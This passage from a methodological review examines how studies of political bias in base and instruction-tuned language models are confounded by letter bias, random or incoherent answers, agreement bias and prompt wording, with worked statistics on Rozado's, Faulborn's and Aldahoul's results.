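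The example applies best to the smallest base models in the census study, whose A-bias is so extreme that an even adjusted answer is almost no evidence of what they prefer. Averaging hides less when the letter bias is weaker. If the letter bias had log-odds of 1, a preference of 0.88 would still average 0.84, with an entropy of 0.63, well below the study's results, which all lie near 1. The larger base models therefore probably had no strong preferences that this prompt could bring out, even on births, where the right guess is obvious. Mild preferences could still have gone unnoticed, because an average of 0.578 has an entropy of 0.98.

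Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found the same problem in chat models in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each, collected 40 answers to every dilemma, and swapped the option labels for half of the answers. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each order, so each option averaged a neutral 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. It scored 0.06 on an index from 0 (always an even split between the options) to 1 (always the same option). Through a different access route and with reasoning on, it scored 0.63 and kept the same letter on only 22% of the dilemmas.

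Won and colleagues claim only that the first reading measured the model's preference for certain letters, not that the second shows its true values. They recommend that researchers who report a neutral result also report how often the model keeps the same letter after the answers are swapped. They estimate that a truly indifferent model would do so by chance on about a third of the dilemmas, so only a clearly higher figure counts as a warning. Researchers can make the same check on base models, and A-bias already provides some of this information. In the invented example, an A-bias of 0.45 out of a possible 0.5 means that 0.518 shouldn't be read as neutrality.

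### Human respondents and base models

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements, and the order of the options affects their choices. Some who have no opinion pick a substantive answer if the survey doesn't offer "don't know". A base model trained on human writing might have absorbed these biases, in which case they would be part of an otherwise realistic imitation of respondents.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models, including the base versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used pairs of Pew questions, each made up of an original and a version with one change. Some changes, such as reversing the order of the options, are known to shift people's answers. Others introduced typing errors as a control, since these should make little difference to people. A model that imitated respondents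 well would shift its answers in the same direction as people after the first kind of change and hardly shift them after the second.

The models generally did not show the human pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the changes that shift people's answers and more sensitive to typing errors. The base models were therefore somewhat more like people than the chat models were in which changes affected them, but the models' answers often did not shift in the same direction as people's.

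The letter bias in the census study also has little in common with human order effects. According to *GYROval*, people favour the first options when they read a list and the last ones when they hear it. The base models preferred the option labelled A even when it was not listed first. Survey researchers shuffle options to cancel a modest bias in people who have read the question. Shuffling can't be expected to work as well on a model whose choice depends almost entirely on the letter.

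Shuffling the answers also does not remove agreement bias. The word "agree" moves with its option, so averaging over the orders leaves a preference for that word unchanged. If a model has log-odds of 1 for "agree" whatever the statement, its adjusted answer will be 73% agreement with both a call for higher taxes and a call for lower ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme preferences for "yes" or "no", depending on the model.

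## Eleven political tests given to five base models, 2024

Rozado had models write their answers and scored them with tests designed to place people on the political spectrum. The Pew and census studies instead took answers from the probabilities of option letters, and neither placed a model on a left-right scale. Rozado ran the tests between December 2023 and January 2024 and published the results in PLoS ONE in July 2024. His paper is the usual source for the claim that base models sit near the political centre.

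David Rozado tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families and, for comparison, 24 conversational models, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Grok. He chose most of the tests because they ranked high in Google's search results. Four, including the Political Compass Test, place the taker on two axes. Another four report how closely the taker agrees with various parties or ideologies, and the remaining three include Pew's Political Typology Quiz. The eleven tests have 401 items in total.

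The chatbots came out left of centre on most of the tests. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to +10, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The Nolan Test, however, classed most of the same chatbots as centrists. Rozado thinks this discrepancy calls for more work on whether such tests are valid. It also means that a centrist score can be due to the test rather than to the chatbot taking it.

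### From a statement to a score

Rozado's script placed each test item and its allowed responses between an opening phrase and a closing phrase prompting the model to choose an answer. It randomly picked the opening phrase from a list of 18 and the closing phrase from a list of 28.

The model then wrote up to 100 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. At temperature T, a token with original probability p is sampled with probability proportional to p^(1/T). Two tokens at 60% and 40% become 64% and 36% at a temperature of 0.7, and 98% and 2% at 0.1. At 0.7, a base model can still continue the same prompt in very different ways.

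Rozado used GPT-3.5 to classify the stance in each response rather than searching for the exact words of the options, because models sometimes express a clear position in other words. If all ten tries at an item failed, the script left it blank, or picked a random answer on the three tests that don't accept blanks. Each model took each test ten times, and Rozado averaged the scores.

On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid. If tries failed independently at that rate, ten in a row would all fail on only about one item in 5,900. So a model that often wrote something other than an answer could still complete almost all of a questionnaire.

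For the chatbots, the script had to pick an answer at random on 105 of 96,240 items, a tiny share but many more than independent failures would produce. GPT-4 had the highest invalid rate among the chatbots, at 33%. At that rate, ten independent failures in a row would occur about once in 65,000 items, and GPT-4 received only 4,010. The chatbots must have failed repeatedly on the same items, probably because a model that declines to take a side on a statement once tends to decline again. The count of 105 excludes the base models, so it doesn't show how many of their answers the script chose.

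### Answers that the classifier could not read

On every check that Rozado reports, the base models' answers were less dependable than the chatbots'.

| Measure | 24 conversational models | 5 base models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid replies, main experiment | 11% | 42% |
| Invalid replies, replication without the closing phrase | 20% | 60% |
| Classifier agrees with a human rater | 93% | 56% |
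| The same agreement corrected for chance (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Median variation between retakes | 6.7% | 18.26% |

Among the chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude Instant gave the most invalid replies, mostly by claiming to have no political preferences. The base models' invalid replies were more often incoherent or unrelated to the options. A chatbot's refusal at least shows that its reply depends on the question, which we can't assume when a base model writes something unrelated.

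The replication dropped the closing phrase, but it also lowered the temperature to 0.1 and raised the maximum length to 300 tokens. Rozado attributes the base models' extra invalid replies to the missing phrase, which is plausible, but the lower temperature may have contributed. At 0.1 a model writes nearly the same continuation each time, so a retry after an invalid reply is likely to produce another one. The chatbots' scores hardly changed in the replication, but the base models had trouble finishing the tests, so the replication gives little support to the base models' scores near the political center.

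To check the classifier, Rozado rated 119 chatbot replies and 110 base-model replies himself. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the base models, agreement of 56% and a kappa of 0.41 imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 25%. The classifier achieved 41% of the possible improvement over chance. Rozado justified using GPT-3.5 with evidence that ChatGPT labels text better than crowdworkers do, but his own check shows that this can't be assumed for base model output.

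A better classifier might not have solved the problem. Rozado was the only human rater, and he notes that people also make mistakes and disagree when they judge a reply's stance. If a base model writes "agree" and then argues the opposite for a paragraph, two careful readers might well code the reply differently. Part of the 44% disagreement may therefore come from replies that have no definite stance.

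The variation between retakes is hard to interpret because Rozado measured it with the coefficient of variation, which works badly on a scale centred on zero. The coefficient is the standard deviation of a model's scores divided by their average. A model whose scores average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2 has a coefficient of 400% in absolute terms, even though its scores stay near the centre. The base models' median of 18.26% therefore presumably reflects scales with a different midpoint. The Nolan Test, for example, places neutrality at 50.

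On a scale of that kind, random answers can produce a similar figure. The eleven tests have about 36 items each, and many divide them between two axes. Suppose an axis has 18 items, each with five options worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and the score is their average. Random answers would score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 8.3, a coefficient of variation of about 17%. Low variation between retakes therefore can't rule out that a base model's answers are random. It is better evidence against randomness for the chatbots, because their scores vary less and fall on the same political side in most tests.

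### How noise pulls a score towards zero

For comparison, Rozado's charts include an imaginary model that chooses every answer at random. On the four two-axis tests, the base models scored very close to the centre and were "mostly indistinguishable" from the random model. Their results on the other seven tests were also mostly near neutral.

One possible explanation is that the base models had no lean. Another is that they had a lean, but too few of their recorded answers expressed it. If a share q of the recorded answers is random, the expected score is

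expected score = (1 − q) × s + q × r

Here, s is the score the model's real answers would produce, r is the average score of random answers, and q is the share of answers that are random. On Rozado's tests r is close to zero, so the measured score is about (1 − q) × s. Random answers therefore shrink the measured lean in proportion to their share.

The table applies this to the chatbots' average economic score on the Political Compass and to a much stronger lean of −8. It is illustrative and assumes that the test simply adds up its answers and that noise affects every item equally.

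| Share of random answers | Expected score for a lean of −3.69 | Expected score for a lean of −8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −3.69 | −8.0 |
| 20% | −2.95 | −6.4 |
| 40% | −2.21 | −4.8 |
| 60% | −1.48 | −3.2 |
| 80% | −0.74 | −1.6 |
| 90% | −0.37 | −0.8 |

Rozado's own figures make a noise level of 80% conceivable. One can treat a kappa of 0.41 as describing a classifier that classifies 41% of the replies correctly and guesses the rest. That alone would shrink a lean of −3.69 to −1.51. If half of the correctly classified replies were unrelated to the statement, only about 20% of the scored answers would carry information about the model's lean.

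The real share could be higher or lower. A classifier that confuses "agree" with "strongly agree" distorts the score less than one that guesses, and Rozado doesn't say how many of the disagreements were this mild. Errors can also bias the score in one direction. If GPT-3.5 tended to classify garbled text as agreement, it would pull the score towards that of someone who agrees with everything. Blanks also shrink the score on any test that counts them as zero.

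Rozado probably could not have distinguished a lean of −0.74 from zero by averaging ten runs. If the 14 economic statements of the Political Compass count equally and the four options score −10, −3.3, +3.3 and +10, random answers give a standard deviation of about 2 in a single run. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.63, so 95% of averages would fall between about −1.2 and +1.2, a range that easily includes −0.74. A researcher would need about 30 runs of one model to distinguish that score from zero with reasonable confidence.

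Pooling the 50 runs from Rozado's five base models might have revealed a shared lean of this size. He reports significance tests for the chatbots but none for the base models, and his phrase "mostly indistinguishable" describes where the points fall on his charts. Averaging ten runs also makes a test-taker that answers at random look more like a consistent centrist, because scores far to the left and right cancel out.

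### The defence against letter bias

Rozado accepts that models' preference for certain option letters may be a limitation, but he doubts that it distorts his results much. The tests presumably order their answers in different ways, so a habit of choosing one position shouldn't consistently favour the left or the right. In support, he notes that random answers score close to the centre on average.

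This is a reasonable defence of the chatbot result. If choosing answers without regard to their content produces scores near the centre, it can't explain the chatbots' average of −3.69. Mixing such answers with real ones would make the lean Rozado measured too small, if anything.

The base models scored near the centre, but Rozado argues that choosing answers at random also produces a central score. Because these models often fail to respond to the question, their scores may reflect answers chosen without regard to content, and are weak evidence of centrist views.

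The defence also doesn't rule out letter bias, because a random taker picks every position equally often. Such a taker will score zero on average even if a test always lists the left-wing answer first, as long as the left-wing and right-wing options on each item balance. A taker that always picks the first option would score at the far left of that test. To rule out letter bias, Rozado would have needed reference takers that always choose the first or the last option.

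A model that always picks the first option will reject every statement on a test that lists "strongly disagree" first throughout. Its score then depends on the balance of left-worded and right-worded statements, which can't be checked with random answers. It seems unlikely that most of eleven separately designed tests would push scores to the left in this way, so the chatbot result probably holds. The variety of the tests supports that result more than the central score of random answers does.

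### Where the chatbots' lean could come from

Rozado considers two explanations for the difference between base models and chatbots. One is that training on internet text leaves a model roughly neutral, and later training adds the lean. The other is that the base model already has a lean from its training text, and later training, even if politically neutral, makes it visible only by teaching the model to answer questions. He says his evidence can neither conclusively support nor reject the second explanation.

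The shrinkage formula shows why the scores can't settle this. Suppose a base model has a lean of −3.69 and gives 80% random answers, so it scores −0.74 on average. If further training teaches it to answer every question coherently without changing its politics, its score moves to −3.69. A researcher comparing the two scores would see a shift of almost three points to the left and could easily attribute it to political content in the later training.

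Rozado's other experiment shows that later training can move a model's politics. He made a left-leaning version of GPT-3.5 by training it further on 34,434 pieces of text from sources such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and a right-leaning version using 31,848 pieces from *National Review* and similar sources. Both collections also included political answers that GPT-3.5 had written. The two versions moved to opposite sides of the four two-axis tests. But GPT-3.5 was already a chatbot that could answer the items, so the experiment doesn't show whether its base model had a political lean.

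A third version, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on texts that try to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives, and it scored closer to the centre. Rozado contrasts its moderate answers with those of the base models, which he thinks leaned in opposite directions and cancelled out, but the paper compares only the models' overall scores.

### How the result reached the public

Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive in both the abstract and the discussion. In a newsletter summary of the preprint, he first describes the base models' answers as politically neutral on average, then repeats that the results are inconclusive. A reader who stopped after the first statement would think the finding was much firmer than he claims.

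The best-known press account left out the warning. In *How Chatbots became Political*, a New York Times opinion piece based on the preprint, Mowshowitz (2024) wrote that most models score near the centre on both axes after their initial training. He attributed this to the amount of text they are trained on from across the political spectrum. That is a sensible hypothesis if a model reproduces the opinions in its training data, but Rozado had not shown that his base models did so. Random answers would also have put them near the centre, whatever the training data contained.

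*Commercial chatbots lean to the left*, a Jabberwocking blog post about the New York Times piece, shortened the finding further, to the claim that the base models were "pretty centrist". It also mistakenly described them as untrained. Base models have learned from a vast amount of political writing, and without training they would have no opinions to measure.

Other outlets kept more of the uncertainty. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left than X* mentioned the base models' "apparent neutrality" but added that a bias from the first stage of training might become visible only after the second. Hedrih (2024), in *Large language models tend to express left-of-center political viewpoints* for the psychology news site PsyPost, reported that the base models often gave "politically neutral or incoherent responses". This is close to what Rozado found, but a neutral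 response is evidence about a model's politics, whereas an incoherent one is mostly evidence that the test didn't work.

Hedrih also concluded that models' ability to give coherent political answers probably comes from later training. Rozado's invalid-answer rates support that claim better than they support any claim about the source of their political lean.

### A second attempt with worked examples

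In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) used few-shot prompting to try to get more coherent answers from six base models. Each long prompt began with a few neutral questions and their answers and ended with the test item. He used three of the earlier two-axis tests, including the Political Compass, and again ran each one ten times per model.

The base models still scored near the centre. Repeating the tests makes it less likely that the original result depended on one style of prompt, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because worked examples can teach a model to give a permitted answer without making its choice depend on the statement. Rozado doesn't report what share of replies to the new prompts was invalid or how the base models' scores compared with random answers, so it is unclear how much the examples helped.

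He did change his interpretation. The same base models leaned slightly left on three measures of text they had generated, so he suggests that incoherent answers may have added noise to their test scores. He also acknowledges that the later stages of training might be entirely neutral, and that chatbots might seem more biased than base models only because bias is hard to measure in a base model.

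## Written answers under thirty prompt versions, 2025

Rozado chose the wording around each test item at random, so we can't tell from his scores how much any particular wording changed them. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied the wording systematically in *Only a Little to the Left*. They gave eleven models 89 political statements, each in thirty prompt versions, and trained a classifier to classify the written answers. The base models again scored around zero overall, but one of them scored as left-wing or strongly right-wing depending on a single introductory sentence.

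The four base models are Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The team also tested a tuned version of each, allowing direct comparisons between base and tuned models that were not possible with the OpenAI models in the Pew study. The other three models, all tuned, are Falcon 40B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Three wordings and ten prefixes

The statements come from the Political Compass Test and the political items of the World Values Survey. Two of the researchers labelled each statement as economic or cultural, and decided whether agreeing with it was left-wing or right-wing. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.77 for the left-right labels, which means they disagreed on roughly ten of the 89 statements if the labels split about evenly. Answers to statements that aren't clearly left-wing or right-wing add noise to a score.

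GPT-4 then wrote two more versions of every statement, a paraphrase and a political opposite. One original praises a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Its opposite calls it crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament and answers to the people through elections. This goes beyond negating the original, because it also praises things that few people of any party would reject. One of the researchers checked all 178 rewritten statements and had GPT-4 redo two.

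Each version appeared with nine prefixes and also with no prefix. Three prefixes asked for a response, three for an opinion, two for a verdict on whether the statement was true, and one for a rating from 1 to 5. Each prompt was run three times, so every model wrote 8,010 replies, for a total of 88,110.

### The score of a model that agrees with everything

Faulborn and colleagues counted the replies that agreed (A), disagreed (D) or stayed neutral (N), separately for left-worded and right-worded statements. They left out unrelated replies.

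bias on one side = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

total bias = (bias on right-worded statements − bias on left-worded statements) / 2

The total ranges from −1 (left) to +1 (right). For the opposite versions, the team swapped the labels "agree" and "disagree", so agreeing with the opposite of a left-worded statement counts as disagreeing with the original.

Suppose a model agrees with everything. For each left-worded statement, agreeing with the original and the paraphrase counts as two agreements, and agreeing with the opposite version counts as one disagreement. The model's bias on the left-worded statements is therefore (2 − 1) / 3, or one third. Its bias on the right-worded statements is also one third, so the two cancel and the total is zero. The table includes other hypothetical models.

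| Model | Left-worded statements | Right-worded statements | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the left-wing side | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Disagrees with everything | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Takes the left-wing side in 40% of replies, agrees regardless in 60% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The subtraction alone would produce these zeros. The opposite versions protect against a false lean from a model that agrees more readily with one set of statements, perhaps because they happen to be milder in tone. If the rewritten versions keep that tone, the false lean shrinks only to a third of its size, because two of the three versions still point the same way.

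The team deliberately defined political bias so that a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite counts as unbiased. This is defensible, since such a model favours neither side, but it groups a model that agrees with anything with one that weighs each statement and comes out in the middle. Indiscriminate agreement is a realistic worry. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that turning questions into a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish.

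The same counts could show whether a model agrees out of habit. Half the sum of the two side scores is zero for the model that always takes the left-wing side and one third for the model that agrees with everything. In the last row it is 0.2, and multiplying by three gives the 60% of replies that agreed regardless of the statement. The check could not distinguish a moderate who finds every statement too strong from a model that rejects everything by habit. Still, it would separate a neutral model from an agreeable one, and anyone could run it on the data Faulborn and colleagues published.

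### Which written answers counted

The team first tried labelling the replies with BART-Large, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Feng and colleagues had used it without further training in an earlier study of political bias. To test it, two of the researchers labelled 264 randomly chosen replies by hand, with an agreement of kappa 0.68, and settled their differences in discussion. The classifier's labels matched theirs poorly, so the team trained it further on 1,320 other replies, which one researcher had labelled as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

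The team kept only labels to which the classifier assigned a confidence of at least 0.9. On those labels, the retrained classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93, roughly double the original's, and it kept about five times as many replies. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of replies belonging under a label that receive it. A study using the original classifier would have had to discard most of its data or accept labels that were often wrong.

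The 0.93 applies only to replies that the classifier labelled with high confidence. The team's figures for the separate labels cover 182 of the 264 test replies, apparently because the confidence cut had removed the other 82. The team also gives no separate accuracy for base models, which presumably wrote about a third of the test replies. Rozado's classifier was much less accurate on base-model replies than on chatbot replies, and a single combined figure could hide a similar gap. In its favour, the new classifier was trained on examples that included 480 from base models. It errs slightly towards "disagree", but if this bias is uniform, it largely cancels when the formula subtracts one side from the other.

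Across all models, the cut removed about a third of the replies. Faulborn and colleagues say that "a large portion" of the base models' replies fell below the cut or counted as unrelated, but they don't give a number. Their test set allows a rough estimate of the usable share across models. Of its 264 replies, 182 passed the cut, and 42 of those were unrelated, which left 140 (53%) that could enter a score. If the same share holds for the full data, the usable share for the base models alone depends on how well the tuned models did.

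| Usable replies, tuned models (assumed) | Usable replies, base models | Replies left per base model | 95% margin, all prefixes | 95% margin, one prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 41% | 3,270 | ±0.03 | ±0.11 |
| 70% | 23% | 1,870 | ±0.05 | ±0.14 |
| 75% | 15% | 1,170 | ±0.06 | ±0.18 |

The margins are 1.96/√n, where n is the number of usable replies. This assumes that every usable reply takes a side and that replies are independent. Replies to the same statement probably resemble each other, which would widen the margins. In the extreme case, where all replies to a statement were identical, the effective n would be 89, the number of statements, and the margin would be ±0.21. Faulborn and colleagues estimated their own intervals by resampling the data 10,000 times, and report that the intervals were significantly wider for the base models than for the tuned versions.

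Rozado's script sometimes replaced unusable replies with random answers. Dropping them is better, but the score then describes only the minority of continuations that look most like answers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* first models whether a language model declines to answer and then, separately, which way its answers lean. It found that off-the-shelf models often avoid ideological prompts, and it questions earlier claims of partisan bias for that reason. A base model that produces unrelated text isn't refusing to answer, but its score should still be reported with how often this happens.

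### Zero overall, left or right by prefix

The tuned models scored significantly further left than their base versions in all three open families. No model was clearly right-wing, and the most left-leaning ones were only about halfway to the left end of the scale. The base models' totals were all around zero. The team calls these models "relatively unbiased" and notes in a footnote that their scores have large uncertainty.

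GPT-4 also scored near the centre, which the team describes as impartiality. It may have done so by writing neutral replies, while a base model may have done so by writing as many left-wing answers as right-wing ones. The share of neutral replies would distinguish the two cases.

Comparing the pairs gives stronger evidence that tuning changes the score than that it changes a model's politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that further training on politically rich text shifted scores no differently from training on neutral text. A shift to the left after tuning therefore doesn't have to come from political content in the tuning data.

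The base models' scores of zero also depend on averaging over the prefixes. Llama 2 7B scored moderately left with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" but far to the right with "Please respond to the provided statement". Its chat version scored on the left with the second prefix. Tuning would therefore seem to move Llama 2 much further left in a study that used only the second prefix than in one that used only the first. Removing the prefix doesn't provide a neutral reference point either, because Mistral's base model was at its most right-wing with no prefix, while Falcon's moved left.

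Some of this could be chance. A model whose true score was zero under every prefix would still score left of zero about half the time and right of zero the other half. With 1,870 usable replies, its most left-wing and most right-wing readings out of ten would typically differ by about 0.22. A change of sign is therefore weak evidence that the prefix matters, so the argument depends on the size of the swing. The team's description of one reading as "greatly biased to the right" suggests a swing too large to be noise alone. The tuned models varied less, apart from GPT-3.5, and changing the prefix did not move them to the right of zero.

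Rewording the statements seems to have mattered less. The team replaced GPT-4's rewritten statements with versions by Llama 3.1 405B. The base models' scores changed by an average of 0.07 for the paraphrases and 0.05 for the opposites, about as much as the tuned models' scores did. The largest change for a base model was 0.15, for Falcon. Faulborn and colleagues call such differences negligible, which is fair for a model at −0.5 but less so for one with a reported score of zero.

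### What an average over prefixes means

The team chose the ten prefixes to test particular effects, such as politeness and emotional appeals, and accepts that another set might give a more valid measure. Because the prefixes are not a random sample of harmless ways to ask a question, their average may not estimate what a typical prompt produces. For example, if a base model scored −0.3 with each of three "opinion" prefixes and +0.3 with each of three "response" prefixes, the average would be zero. Replacing two of the response prefixes with opinion prefixes that also give −0.3 would change the average to −0.2, even though the model is the same.

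Base models pose a further difficulty because the prefix is part of the document they continue. "Please respond to the provided statement" might suggest a worksheet and "Give your opinion" a debate page, and different kinds of people write on each. Each score could then be accurate for its own kind of document, while the average would describe neither. This is a guess about Llama 2, since the scores alone don't show what sort of text it was imitating, but it would explain a swing that harmless changes in wording should not cause.

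Faulborn and colleagues define ideology as a stable set of connected ideas. If a model argues for both sides, they write, "we cannot reliably position it on an ideological scale", and so it would not count as biased. Yet their formula places such a model at the exact centre of the scale. Their definition could have led them to report these results differently.

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024) counts a model as politically biased only if its answers stay the same however the prompt is phrased, and as having a political worldview only if those answers also fit together across policies. Llama 2 7B's answers here change with the phrasing, so by this standard it shows neither. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument, that inconsistent answers may reflect a lack of understanding instead of a stable bias. *Navigating the digital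 spectrum* (2026), which studies small chat models, starts from the hypothesis that when the smallest Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models score near the centre, they are often responding only weakly to the meaning of the statements.

### Open answers and a validated survey

Faulborn and colleagues recommend written answers over ratings because people rarely restrict language models to a single token. They also tested whether a rating can replace written answers. For eight of the eleven models, the score from the 1-to-5 prompt differed greatly from the average over the other prefixes, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable. With the 1-to-5 prompt, Falcon 7B Instruct moved right, Llama 2 13B Chat moved left, and the base version of Llama 2 13B scored near the centre. They conclude that a constrained answer very likely misses a model's "real bias level".

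That conclusion assumes that the average of the other prompts is the real level. But the prompt with no prefix, which allows free writing, also differed greatly from the average in ten of the eleven models, so by the same reasoning it would miss the real level too. The team does report that constraining the answers caused far larger shifts, which supports their preference. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) cites another comparison that supports it, in which GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B often stayed neutral or refused to answer multiple-choice prompts but gave more ideological answers to open ones. Free writing has less of an advantage with a base model, because it also gives the model more room to wander away from the question.

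They also recommend using survey items that researchers have designed, tested and documented. They criticise the Political Compass Test for its loaded wording, thin documentation and irrelevant statements, such as one about astrology. The choice of survey affected the results. The two surveys' rankings of the eleven models had a correlation of 0.6 on the cultural axis and 0.71 on the economic one. These figures imply that, of the 55 possible pairs of models, about eleven were in a different order on the cultural axis and eight on the economic one. One base model, Llama 2 13B, had significantly different total scores on the two surveys, so its place near the centre depended partly on the questions.

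The team illustrates the problem with two answers from GPT-3.5. The model agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey item that government should do more to provide for everyone. The team attributes the opposite leanings to the framing. However, a tendency to agree with any statement would produce the same two answers, and an ordinary person who wants a generous welfare state with a duty to work would also give them. A survey that is valid for people is also not automatically valid for a model, particularly after another model has rewritten the survey's items.

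Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that prompting may not be the best way to measure bias in base models. They used it to give base and tuned models the same test, and kept only a limited share of the base models' replies to protect quality. Their abstract is more cautious than their results section. In the abstract, they report that measures of political bias are often unstable and that tuned models generally lean further left, but they do not call the base models neutral.

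## US election-survey items given to base and tuned versions of the same models, 2025 to 2026

Faulborn and colleagues let their base models write freely and had to discard a large share of the replies. Aldahoul and colleagues asked for a single word, "Support" or "Oppose", and checked whether the answers stayed the same when the two options were swapped. The answers mostly stayed the same for three base models, two of which still scored near the political centre on both surveys. This is stronger evidence of a centrist leaning than a central score alone, because a model that answers at random or by option order would fail the check.

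The items come from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), which surveyed about 60,000 Americans around each of the 2022 and 2024 elections. The 2022 set contains 46 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, gun control, healthcare and policing. For the 2026 version of their paper, the team gave items from both years to the base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Scores on a scale built from voters

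Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" first and five with "Oppose" first, and the team kept the most frequent answer, so a six-to-four split counted the same as a unanimous result. In the main part of the study, the team set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. If they did the same here, the five runs in each order would be nearly identical, and repeated answers would not show a strong preference, because a model that gave "Support" a probability of 51% would choose it all five times.

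To place the answers on a left-right scale, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents. In its usual form the score is

score = Σ w × (x − x̄)

where x is the answer to an item, x̄ is the respondents' average answer and w is the item's weight. Zero is the position of the average respondent. In 2022 this one sum captured 32% of the variation in voters' answers. Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

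The base models scored within about one point of respondents who identified with neither party, except for Llama in 2022, which scored between weak and strong Democrats. All the tuned versions scored further left, close to −2.75 in 2022 and between −1.84 and −2.66 in 2024, when strong Democrats averaged −2.53. The base scores for Falcon and Qwen in the table are inferred from their tuned scores and the reported shifts.

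| Model | Base score, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2024 | Conservative answers, base, 2022 | Conservative answers, tuned, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 3 | about +0.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.73 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about +0.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 |

The last two columns come from percentages in the supplement. These are labeled in the caption as shares of the answered items, but they match the published variances only if they are read as shares of all 46 items.

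Random answers would also score near the centre. If answers count as +1 and −1 and the squared weights add up to one, which is a common convention, random answers have a standard deviation of one point on this scale. Random answering could easily produce Falcon's 17 conservative answers or Qwen's 21, but it would produce 12 or fewer, as Llama gave, only about once in 1,200 runs. For Falcon and Qwen, the only evidence against random answering comes from the order swap.

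### What the order swap can rule out

The base version of Mistral Nemo always chose whichever option came first, so its votes split five to five. The team left it out because it had no most frequent answer to score. The tuned version was also more sensitive to option order than the other three tuned models. Its CES answers had a Fleiss' kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.54 across different orders, compared with at least 0.69 for the others.

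Leaving out Mistral Nemo was reasonable, but the finding therefore covers only the three base models that passed, out of the four the team tried.

Those three gave the same most frequent answer in both orders on more than 85% of the items. The next table shows how some simple test-takers would do.

| How the test-taker answers | Agreement between the two orders |
| --- | --- |
| By content | 1.00 |
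| By flipping a coin | 0.50 |
| Always the first option | 0 |
| Always "Support" | 1.00 |
| "Support" at random 92% of the time | 0.85 |

Coin flips would exceed 0.85 on 46 items about once in six million tries. Order can't explain the result either, because changing it could have altered at most six of the 46 answers.

However, a model that always answers "Support" because of agreement bias passes the test perfectly, because the word "Support" moves with its option. The last row shows that a model can reach 0.85 even by answering at random, as long as it says "Support" often enough. That model's kappa would be near zero, because its agreement is no better than chance, but the team reports only raw agreement for the base models.

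On the CES, a tendency to support whatever is proposed would move a model's score towards the middle, because support is the liberal answer on some items, such as a ban on assault rifles, and the conservative answer on others, such as easier concealed-carry permits. The three base models answered nearly the same items but gave clearly different numbers of conservative answers, so they can't all have supported every proposal, though a weaker tendency to do so is harder to rule out.

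Suppose that half the items have liberal wording and half conservative, and that each base model already has the lean of its tuned version but says "Support" regardless of content on a share q of the items. On those items, half its answers will be conservative. The share needed to produce the base model's result is

q = (c_base − c_tuned) / (0.5 − c_tuned)

where c is the conservative share of the answered items.

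| Model | Conservative share, base | Conservative share, tuned | Items that the habit must decide | Resulting share of "Support" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 3 | 41% | 21% | 70% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% | 27% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 20% | 89% | 95% |

A fairly mild habit of answering "Support" could explain Llama's score, but the habit would have to decide almost every answer to explain Qwen's. That seems strained, though the published figures don't rule it out. The share of "Support" answers would largely settle the matter, but Aldahoul and colleagues don't report it. If Qwen's base version said "Support" 95% of the time, its central score would be an artefact of the wording, but if it did so about half the time, this explanation would fail.

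The paper reports invalid answers only by item. For 2022, the base versions of Falcon, Qwen and Llama had a valid answer on 41, 45 and 46 of the 46 items, respectively. Each item had ten chances, which can hide a high failure rate, as retries did in Rozado's study. These results are therefore not directly comparable with the 42% of replies that were invalid in that study, although they look far better.

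### How much of the lean came from tuning

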